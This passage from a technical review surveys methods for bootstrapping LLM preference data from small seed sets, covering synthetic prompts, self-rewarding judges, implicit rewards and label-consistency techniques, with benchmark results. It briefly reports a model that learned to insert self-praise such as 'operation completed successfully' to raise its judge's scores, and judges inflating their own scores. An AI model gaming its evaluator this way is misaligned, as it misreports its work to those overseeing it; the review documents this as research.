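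In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues tested whether the new prompts add anything beyond the seed data. They trained Llama3-8B directly on the 18,000 seed examples in several ways. Imitating the GPT-4 Turbo answers gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.1. The best of these methods then added preference training, with the GPT-4 Turbo answer as chosen and the newly trained model's own answer as rejected, and reached 24.6. Training on the same pairs more than once lowered the result to 22.4, so there was little more to gain from the seed in this form. SynPO reached 32.1 after four rounds.

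SynPO scored 10.6 after the first round and 23.4 after the second, and overtook the best direct use only in the third. By the end it had trained on up to 40,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the seed could supply. It also uses the seed answers to produce new ones. In each round, it trains a "response improver" to rewrite the current model's answers to seed prompts so that they resemble GPT-4 Turbo's. The improver then rewrites answers to the new prompts, and these rewrites become the chosen answers. The rise from 24.6 to 32.1 therefore reflects the whole procedure, and how much of it comes from more varied prompts is unknown. In the earlier comparison, a single round with SynPO prompts scored 24.3, against 10.6 here, so other details of the setup can matter far more than the source of the prompts.

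### Prompts from personas

Another way to vary prompts is to use personas. A persona is a short description of a person, such as a beekeeper or a tax accountant, and the model writes a question that this person might ask an assistant.

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a complete loop called Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO). The model writes one prompt for each persona, samples two answers, judges which is better and trains on the resulting pairs. SAO has no seed set of prompts or preference pairs, but it does have outside input. Its personas come from Persona Hub, a collection derived automatically from web data. Its starting models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned, whereas a loop that starts from a base model must get that training from its seed set.

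In an experiment with Gemma and 10,000 training examples, 45.7 percent of the prompts generated without personas were repeats, compared with 0.7 percent of those generated with personas. The repeats with personas occurred only when the model declined to write a prompt for a persona. Training raised the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as grader, from 39.3 percent to 72.3 percent with personas and 62.5 percent without. A 9-billion-parameter model thus writes many duplicate prompts when nothing varies the request, at least at the fairly low sampling temperature of 0.6, but training on those prompts still helps.

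But less repetition does not always improve results. UltraFeedback prompts had no repeats, yet gave a win rate of only 55.8 percent when SAO generated and judged the answers. Yin and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback's mathematics and reasoning questions lowered the win rate, because the model cannot reliably answer them correctly. If so, the persona prompts did better partly because they left out a difficult subject, and this loss of prompt coverage may raise scores on a chat benchmark. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell only slightly after the full SAO training, from 82.3 to 80.3 percent.

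More personas brought limited gains. Yin and colleagues report that performance levels off after 10,000 examples, and the plain win rate stays at 72 to 74 percent. But the length-controlled win rate rose from about 70 percent with 10,000 examples to 76 percent with 60,000, so changes in answer length probably hid some further improvement.

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) tested persona-based generation on creative writing prompts and found that it increased variety in wording only with larger models. Adding fine detail to the personas made no noticeable difference, which suggests that choosing many different personas matters more than describing each one at length. The study did not measure variety in meaning, so it does not contradict the drop in repeated prompts that SAO achieved.

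### Prompts from documents

Keywords and personas give the model only a hint of a topic. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a whole web document. The model first invents a user who might be reading the document and a reason for that user to ask for help, then writes the request. In one example, the document is about a genetic test on thyroid samples. The model imagines a medical researcher working on a diagnostic tool, and the prompt asks how to design one that avoids the weaknesses of existing tests.

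The method still needs seed prompts as examples of good requests. Zhu and colleagues gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score the remaining 690,000 instructions on seven criteria for difficulty and clarity. The 29,000 with full marks became the seed. They then worked backwards from each seed prompt, using Google to find a relevant web page and the model to invent a user and a motive. With these as examples, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated new prompts from documents in mathematics and code collections and in FineWeb, another collection of web text. Filtering left a million prompts, which they call SynthQuestions.

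In samples of 10,000 prompts, SynthQuestions had a higher Vendi score than any of the other synthetic datasets they compared. More informative is an experiment that takes the documents away. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts from seed examples alone, much as Self-Instruct does, and trained Llama-3-8B on them:

| 100,000 training prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mathematics and code documents | 15.6 | 58.3 |
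| Web documents only | 15.5 | 50.3 |
| Seed examples, similar ones shown together | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Seed examples, chosen at random | 10.6 | 43.8 |

The prompts from seed examples did worse even though the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote them. In mathematics, the second row shows that 8 of the 13 points between the first and third rows on GSM8K come from the special documents, and the other 5 from using general web documents. The seed set here was also far larger than 175 tasks, so having too few examples doesn't fully explain why growing prompts from them works less well.

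These results come from ordinary training on prompts with answers, but Zhu and colleagues also tested the prompts in DPO. They took 100,000 prompts from each of four synthetic datasets, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five answers to each, and used a separate reward model to form preference pairs. With SynthQuestions prompts, their model's plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 19.2 to 33.8 percent. With the other three sets, it reached between 28.5 and 28.9 percent. The same models wrote and scored the answers for all four datasets, so this is fairly good evidence that the prompts themselves matter. However, this setup distills from a larger model, and the advantage might be different if an 8-billion-parameter model answered and judged the prompts itself.

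### What each method takes from outside

By the strict definition of a fixed seed set, only the first two of these methods qualify:

| Method | Seed | Writer of the prompts | What comes from outside the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 handwritten tasks | GPT-3, the model under training | Nothing beyond what GPT-3 learned in pretraining |
| SeDi-Instruct | The same tasks, gradually replaced by generated ones | GPT-3.5 | No new text, but a separate and larger model |
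| SynPO | 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-4 Turbo answers | A copy of the starting model | Keywords from a million web paragraphs |
| SAO | None | The model under training | Personas derived from web data |
| SynthQuestions | 29,000 prompts from public conversations | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Web documents, plus mathematics and code |

Web documents are not a sample of the requests people make to an assistant. All three methods that use them take whatever topics come up, except where the developers deliberately add a subject, as SynthQuestions does with mathematics documents.

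Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, look for gaps in an instruction set and write prompts to fill them. They used a language model to tag about 7 million existing instructions with the knowledge and skills each requires, and deliberately included instructions with rare tags among their seeds. They then trained a model on the seeds and harder variations of them. A stronger model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers, identified its errors and wrote new prompts targeting those weaknesses. They chose this approach because adding seeds or generating more variations often gave redundant results. It can fill gaps that random keywords would miss, but it needs a very large pool of instructions and a stronger model, and a developer with only a few thousand seed examples may have neither.

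## Labelling new pairs with a judge trained on the seed

New prompts become preference data only after a judge picks the better of two answers. In a bootstrapped loop, the ability to judge has to come from the seed or from the model's earlier training. Yuan and colleagues included examples of judging in the seed to teach this skill.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 70B on a seed set of 3,200 Open Assistant requests, each paired with its top-ranked answer, and 1,630 judging examples. A judging example contains a request, an answer and a scoring guide, followed by a short justification and a score out of 5. The guide adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs with this guide, but on only 26.6 percent with an older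 guide that asked it to choose one of five quality levels.

In each round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the manner of Self-Instruct. The model under training sampled four answers to each prompt, scored every answer three times and averaged the scores. The best and worst answers formed a pair, but if their scores tied, the prompt was discarded. The first round trained on 3,964 pairs and the second on 6,942. Claude 2 provided some outside judgement by comparing the model's answers every 200 training steps to decide when training should stop.

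| | Seed training only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (percent) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings (percent of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (probably in characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

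The model became slightly better at judging, although the rounds added no new judging examples. The researchers suggest that judging is a form of instruction-following, so it improves as the model gets better at following instructions.

Without the judging examples at the start, the model gave most answers a 4, and so many scores tied that the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The later models still improved, but by much less. The rejected answers also helped. A model trained instead on 11,254 answers with perfect scores and no rejected ones was no better than the model trained on the seed answers alone.

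The ties may also leave the training pairs covering fewer topics than the generated prompts, because a prompt contributes no pairs if the judge cannot tell its answers apart. The paper doesn't report which kinds of prompts dropped out.

Answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates aren't corrected for this. Three of the researchers, comparing answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, also preferred the later models, but people can favor long answers too. Later reruns with smaller models give mixed results. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct raised the plain win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, but the length-controlled rate only from 23.5 to 24.0. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) kept answers at about 2,000 characters by choosing pairs differently. Its self-rewarding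 loop raised the length-controlled rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 25.5 to 35.5 percent in four rounds. The loop can therefore produce gains beyond those from length, but it seems to need a safeguard against the judge's bias toward long answers.

Yuan and colleagues did not measure response diversity, and their other results cannot substitute for that measurement. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a judge can reveal that answers have become alike only if developers use it to assess the answers' diversity.

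### What the results suggest about the seed

A plot of text embeddings in the paper bears on whether the seed limits what the loop learns. The plot uses t-SNE, which shows the embeddings in two dimensions and usually places similar texts close together. The prompts from the first round overlap the seed prompts, as Yuan and colleagues wanted.

This is expected, because every request for new prompts includes six from the seed. But distances and areas in a t-SNE plot have no reliable meaning, so the plot cannot show how much of the seed's range the new prompts cover. The plot also leaves out the second round, though including it could not have shown the loop narrowing its own prompts, because the same fixed model wrote the prompts in both rounds. In a small side test, the researchers had the trained models write prompts instead. Each model produced new instructions in all 30 trials, but the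 paper does not compare how varied those instructions were.

Some skills improved less than others. The MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose by 0.34 points, compared with 0.55 for the other categories. On AlpacaEval, mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the Open Assistant seed data, which has relatively few reasoning tasks.

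The MT-Bench difference reverses when gains are measured relative to the starting scores, with 9 percent for mathematics, code and reasoning and 6 percent for the rest. The individual categories, which have only ten questions each, don't fit the explanation well either. Mathematics and reasoning each gained 0.45 points, almost as much as writing, which gained 0.48. Coding gained only 0.10, but so did the humanities, where the score was already close to the maximum of 10.

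Even a clear difference could have other causes. Llama 2 was weak at mathematics, so all four sampled answers may often have been wrong, and a judge with the same weakness could not reliably pick out a correct answer when there was one. The scoring guide also has no separate point for correctness. To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers would need to run the loop from two seed sets of equal size, one with more reasoning tasks, while keeping the model, judging examples and number of rounds the same. Yuan and colleagues ran only one seed set in one setting, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

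### Errors that the model and its judge share

When one model both writes and scores the answers, the same mistake can affect both steps. Suppose the model has learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives it in three of its four answers. When it scores them, it relies on the same wrong date and will probably rank the correct answer last. DPO then makes that answer less likely, and in the next round all four answers may contain the error. If they do, even a better judge could not correct it, because this loss of variety has left no answer with the right date to choose.

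A separate judge also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the model it judges. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that using the same weights to write and judge answers amplifies a model's existing biases. For language tasks, it uses GPT-4o to judge the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with help from web search and a separate reward model. This is distillation from a far more capable model, so better results do not show how much harm the shared weights were doing.

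A model can learn tricks that raise its judge's scores whether or not the two share weights. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how software environments respond learned to do this by adding praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

Much of the research on shared errors concerns self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own answers. A judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares those scores with trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers. If a judge gives its own answer 9 and another model's answer 7, but the gold score for its own answer is 8.5, the bias is 0.5, not the 2-point gap between the judge's scores.

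The size of the bias varies widely between judges. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did. Using a related model as the judge may not remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that models built on Qwen tended to favor one another.

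These studies mostly compare a judge's own answers with those of other models, but in a self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the model itself. If the judge added half a point to everything it wrote, no pair's label would change. Self-preference affects the labels only if the judge prefers some of its own answers over others, for example those closest to its usual style. *UDA* suggests that judges may favor familiar styles because they assign those styles higher probability. If so, each round would make the most typical answers even more common and reduce response diversity.

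There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with prompted judges. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites several recent results in which rewards derived from a model's own outputs push it toward the answers it already gave most often, but excludes judges like that of Yuan and colleagues from its analysis. The convergence theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does not answer the question either, because its reward is the answer's log-probability under the model.

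### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains judging directly by adding a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements and picks the more accurate one. Training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, further trained on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues, and uses 20,000 of their generated prompts, 5,000 in each of four rounds.

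For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The meta-judge then compares the judgements of the answer whose scores varied most, two at a time. The best and worst of these judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers. Only the first two rounds include the judgement pairs.

A second change deals with length. The method treats answers with scores near the top as equally good and uses the shortest as the chosen answer. It uses the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets how wide these two score ranges are. If scores run from 2 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 3.8, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.2.

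With judge training, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from the original model's 22.9 percent to 39.4 percent. The self-rewarding loop with length control but no judge training reached 35.5 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the scores were 29.1 with judge training and 27.3 without it, with margins of error of about two points either way.

The judge improved less steadily. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2 percent at the start to 66.6 after the second round, then fell to 63.0 after the fourth. The researchers think it fell because the model's answers had moved too far from the human-written ones in the test.

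The meta-judge, which was the same model as the judge, also developed a bias towards high scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Training on those choices passed the bias to the judge, whose average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With nearly every answer close to full marks, the differences that decide a pair became small, and the researchers acknowledge that further improvement was hard to detect.

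The researchers report little about diversity. They typically removed no more than 50 exact duplicates from the 35,000 answers in each round. That rules out word-for-word repetition, but thousands of answers could still follow the same outline.

### Checking labels for consistency

Another approach is to trust the model's labels only as far as they are consistent. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare labels from successive rounds. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate *C* is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight of them, *C* for that prompt is 0.8. The loss then mixes each preference pair with its reverse:

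$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The first answer in each bracket is treated as chosen. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model's preference for the chosen answer toward 100 percent, but with *C* at 0.8, this loss is lowest when the preference is 80 percent. This is meant to stop the model from learning a firm preference between two answers that are about equally good.

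CREAM's main experiments label pairs with the implicit reward, not a prompted judge. The seed is about 3,400 Open Assistant examples, and most of the prompts come from the training sets of the five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks used for testing. With Llama 3, average accuracy after seed training was 80.2 percent. An ordinary loop raised it to 81.0 in the first round, but accuracy then fell every round, reaching 68.6 after the fifth. With CREAM, accuracy peaked at 83.7 after the third round and was 82.7 after the fifth.

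Better labels may not explain all of this. The average consistency rate in the first round was only 0.39, so the reversed pairs had more weight in the loss than the original ones, yet accuracy rose to 81.7. Consistent labels can also be wrong. If both models rank longer answers higher, their rankings will match, and CREAM will treat the labels as reliable.

Wang and colleagues did not measure diversity. Their loss could plausibly help preserve it, since an ordinary loop shifts probability from one good answer to another for no good reason. But they tested the model on a single answer per question, always taking the most likely next word, so their tests would not have shown any effect on diversity.

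*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* instead compares two labels from the same model in the same round, one from a prompted judge and one from the implicit reward. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B, the two labels disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected by chance. Self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) adds a penalty for disagreement to the training loss and runs DPO only on pairs where both labels agree. To reduce the judge's sensitivity to wording and order, it averages the results from two judging prompts, each with the answers in both orders.

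After three rounds on existing prompts from the Alpaca dataset, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8 to 24.9 percent, compared with 15.9 percent using labels from an external reward model. Agreement seems to identify better labels, because on a benchmark of pairs with known preferences, matching labels were more accurate than either kind alone. However, average answer length roughly doubled, from 953 to 1,941.

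The paper doesn't measure diversity either, and the method could affect it differently from CREAM. SCIR drops disputed pairs and trains the model to give both kinds of label more confidently, while CREAM keeps disputed pairs and makes their labels less certain. If the model's two labels agree more often on some topics or styles, SCIR's filter will shift the training data toward those.

Both studies also found that prompted judges did worse than the implicit reward in small models. In the CREAM experiments, two rounds with a prompted judge lowered Llama 3's average accuracy from 80.2 to 77.2 percent, and adding the consistency rate brought it back only to 80.6. With Mistral-7B, three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding gave a length-controlled win rate of 10.7 percent when the judge labelled the pairs and 14.2 percent when the implicit reward did.

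## Labelling new pairs with the model's implicit reward

Labelling pairs with the implicit reward needs no judging prompt and no written verdict, so it is fast and works even in small models. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) compared it with a prompted judge on Mistral-7B. Pairs built from implicit rewards overlapped more with the pairs that Claude 3 picked (74 percent, against 62 for the prompted judge), and the work took 4.3 hours instead of 54.6. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, could not act as a judge: when asked for a score, it wrote general remarks about scoring instead.

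### Spread Preference Annotation

SPA, the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from a Mistral-7B model trained on instructions but not on preferences. DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3 percent of UltraFeedback, produces the first model that can label new pairs. Three rounds follow, on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

The outside labels stay fixed at 2,000, but the prompts are new in every round. Kim and colleagues took these prompts from the rest of UltraFeedback, without the answers and labels, so the prompts cover about the same range of topics as the seed. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) lists the labelled pairs and a supply of unseen prompts as SPA's two requirements. A developer with only the seed would have to generate new prompts, and SPA's results don't show how well that would work.

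For each prompt, the latest model samples two answers. SPA then calculates how strongly that model, written π_(i−1), prefers one to the other, with the model from before preference training, π_init, as the reference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

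Suppose the log-likelihood ratio is 5 for the first answer and −2 for the second. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2. The difference is 0.7, so the probability that the first answer is preferred is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. This is above 0.5, so the first answer is labelled as chosen. A log-likelihood ratio of 5 means that training has made the answer about 150 times as likely. If the answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 2.5 percent rise in the probability of each token is enough to produce that change.

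The label records only which answer won, so a pair at 0.67 enters training in the same form as a pair at 0.99. To limit the damage from wrong labels, SPA identifies the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest confidence during training and applies label smoothing to them. The loss for each of these pairs is a weighted sum of the losses for the original and reversed labels, as in CREAM, but with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore aims at a 90 percent preference for the chosen answer in these pairs.

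The model under training is a poor check on these labels, because it started the round as the same model that assigned them. SPA therefore measures confidence with an extrapolated model, an estimate of what the current model would be like after stronger preference training. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

$$\tilde{h} = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

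If training has raised a token's logit from 2 to 3 and λ is ½, the extrapolated logit is 3.5. Kim and colleagues set λ to ½, ¼ and ⅛ in the three rounds. The step adds almost no computation, since DPO computes both sets of logits anyway.

However, the extrapolated model only exaggerates what training has already done, so it is not an independent check. If it multiplied every difference in implicit reward by 1.5, the least confident tenth would be the same pairs as before. Any change in which pairs SPA softens must come from the rescaling that makes the probabilities for each token add up to one.

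### How well SPA works

The table compares SPA with other ways of training the same model. PairRM is a separate reward model trained on about 500,000 preference pairs.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback's labels | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |
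| Repeated rounds, labels from a prompted judge | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| Repeated rounds, labels from PairRM | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

SPA does better than the model trained on all the labels, but the two differ in more than their labels. That model learned from answers other models had written, while SPA learned from its own. The PairRM row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of loop with a different labeller. SPA is clearly ahead of PairRM on AlpacaEval and about level with it on MT-Bench.

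Most of the gain comes from the basic loop. Without smoothing or extrapolation, SPA reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.41. Smoothing raised it to 14.7 and extrapolation to 15.39, but extrapolation lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.09 to 6.94.

The choice of reference model matters more. Kim and colleagues took a model that had scored 10.57 after one round and ran the second round without smoothing, labelling the pairs in different ways. The score rose to 15.08 when they measured the implicit reward against the original model, and to 13.73 when they measured it against the previous round's model. With no reference model, so that the more probable answer always won, it rose to 12.83.

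That last rule always reinforces whatever the model already tends to write. An implicit reward is less biased toward typical answers, since an answer equally common under both models scores zero, but it favors the kinds of answers that seed training made more common.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 11.88 after the first round to 16.23 after the second, then fell slightly to 15.39 after the third, even though the third had the most prompts. Answers also got longer, from 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 after training on the seed data and 2,749 after two rounds. Adding a length penalty to the labelling step reduced the length after two rounds to 2,448 characters, but it also lowered the length-controlled win rate to 14.46.

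Longer answers were not always more accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the original model's answer correctly gives the University of Michigan as the place where Google co-founder Larry Page earned his first degree. SPA's answer is several times as long and wrongly gives Stanford. On MT-Bench, coding scores barely improved and mathematics scores fell. An implicit reward doesn't check facts or calculations, so neither result is surprising.

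The method helped other models too, but less. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 24.17 after seed training to 25.03, while the plain rate rose from 25.39 to 34.84. Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, gained about one point in the length-controlled rate. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gains in the stronger ones were small, so SPA may not help a current model as much.

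### What the tests of the seed measure

Kim and colleagues varied the size of the seed and ran two rounds each time. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Share of UltraFeedback's labels | Approximate number of pairs | DPO on the seed only | SPA after two rounds | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.5 |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.7 |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.2 |
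| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.2 |

The loop improves every model, and the improvement grows with the size of the seed set, up to 2,000 pairs, so the loop doesn't replace labels. After two rounds of SPA, a model that started with 500 labelled pairs still scores below the 11.37 reached with 6,000 labelled pairs and no loop.

They also drew three different random samples of 2,000 pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rates were 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38, while the plain win rates differed by at most a third of a point. Seed training alone had given 9.03, 8.74 and 9.54, so the loop widened the differences between samples. The 2.6-point gap between the highest and lowest results is larger than the combined effect of smoothing and extrapolation. With the lowest-scoring sample, the 2,000-pair row in the table would be much closer to the 1,000-pair row.

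A third test used no seed pairs. The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct and the reference was its base version, so the implicit reward measured what instruction training had changed. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14 to 11.59. This loop still relied on human guidance, which came from the instruction data instead of preference pairs.

All three tests measure the quality of answers, not their diversity. A model could do equally well from all three samples even if its answers became more uniform each time or its mix of preference features shifted. The samples were also much alike, since a topic that makes up 1 percent of UltraFeedback would contribute about 20 pairs to each. Stable results across them are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a seed that lacks a topic altogether. The later prompts come from the same dataset, so they would probably have supplied the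 missing topic anyway.

### Replaying the seed in DICE

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar loop called DICE. It starts with far more labels than SPA because its two models, Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had already been trained with DPO on the full UltraFeedback dataset. The loop then uses about 10,000 of those pairs, with both their prompts and labels fixed. All of its prompts come from this sample, and every round mixes some of the original pairs back into the training data.

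The model samples 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. The score is the implicit reward with a penalty for length:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |*y*| is the number of characters in the answer. DICE searches for the α at which chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. In Zephyr's first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones without a penalty, and 21 characters shorter with α at 0.023.

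Most of Zephyr's improvement in that round depends on this correction. Zephyr started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.69. One round without replayed pairs raised it to 13.32 with no length penalty and to 18.88 with one. Doubling the penalty shortened answers to 876 characters and gave a win rate of 14.40. SPA lost quality when it penalized length, perhaps because it has only two answers to choose from, so the shorter one is often worse.

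Mixing in the old pairs is called experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning that helps a model retain what it learned earlier. Chen and colleagues tried several proportions. The scores below seem to come from the better of two rounds:

| Share of original pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
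| 10% | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| All | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

The case for replay is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. With Zephyr, 50 percent replay worked best, but 25 percent did worse than none, which looks more like noise than a trend. The 50 percent mix also beat no replay on Arena-Hard by only 18.4 to 17.6, which is within the margin of error. With Llama 3, 10 percent replay made almost no difference and anything more did harm. The researchers attribute the difference between the two models to the quality of their own answers, since a better model needs less old data.

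Replay might still help with diversity, because the original pairs contain answers from many different models. The paper doesn't test this.

Repeating the original pairs alone was much worse for Zephyr, whose win rate fell to 4.58 in the second round. New answers are therefore valuable even when their labels are imperfect. But even with new answers, DICE's win rate dropped in a third round, from 20.71 to 14.02 with Zephyr and from 27.55 to 20.61 with Llama 3. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed. SPA used new prompts each round and lost less than a point in its third, which fits their explanation, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

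### How far the labels can be trusted

Chen and colleagues also checked the labels directly, on 500 pairs of answers from Zephyr's first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of them. An ordinary reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs agreed on 62.4 percent, and one trained on 555,000 pairs on 65.6 percent.

However, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit rewards consistently did worse than separately trained reward models in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tries to explain this gap.

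The results are compatible if implicit rewards work best on a model's own answers to familiar kinds of prompts, the case the DICE check covered. Chen and colleagues accept that separate reward models do better across a wider range of tasks when they have enough data. In bootstrapping, labels may therefore become less reliable as new prompts differ more from the seed set. A developer who adds unusual prompts to widen coverage may get the worst labels on those prompts. SPA and DICE avoided the problem by taking all their prompts from UltraFeedback.

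### Selecting pairs by margin in SeRA

SeRA uses implicit rewards to choose among existing pairs as well as to label new ones. The margin of a pair is the log-likelihood ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer's ratio is 1 and the rejected answer's is 3, the margin is −2, which means the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

The first round is ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. In each later round, Ko and colleagues keep the 70 percent of original pairs with the largest margins. They also sample four answers to each prompt, pair the best with the worst, and add the new pairs with the largest margins until the dataset is back to its original size. To make the margins depend less on any one model, they average the implicit rewards from the last two rounds, with a weight of 0.3 on the older round.

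The reasoning is that neural networks learn the main pattern in their data first and accidental ones, such as a link between length and preference, later. Pairs with small margins are more likely to teach the accidental patterns. With TinyLlama, selection reduced the share of variation in implicit reward explained by answer length from 13 to 8 percent, while the share explained by GPT-4's scores stayed at 8 percent.

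Claude 3 compared the trained models with their starting versions on UltraFeedback's test prompts. TinyLlama won 59.8 percent of the time after DPO, 64.4 percent after an iterative version and 73.1 percent after SeRA. When the researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels, the win rates fell to 53.6, 56.2 and 68.3 percent. Selection by margin is evidently good at finding mislabelled pairs. With clean labels, SeRA kept improving slightly through five rounds, reaching 74.8 percent, perhaps because so much of its data still came from the original set. These win rates are not corrected for response length.

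Selection could also narrow the data. Ko and colleagues compared the pairs that TinyLlama, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B kept. Of the pairs that either of any two models kept, both kept at least 83 percent, compared with about 54 percent if each had kept a random 70 percent of the data. The models therefore discarded largely the same pairs. Some of these are errors, but others may record subtle or minority preferences that conflict with the general pattern. Ko and colleagues do not report which topics or preference features the discarded pairs involve.

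Adding more self-generated pairs helped up to twice the size of the original dataset. At three times the size, the win rate dipped. The researchers mention "duplicate/less-diverse generated data" as a possible cause but did not measure it.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, arguing that these produce the largest updates and so teach the model most. Training on this subset beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

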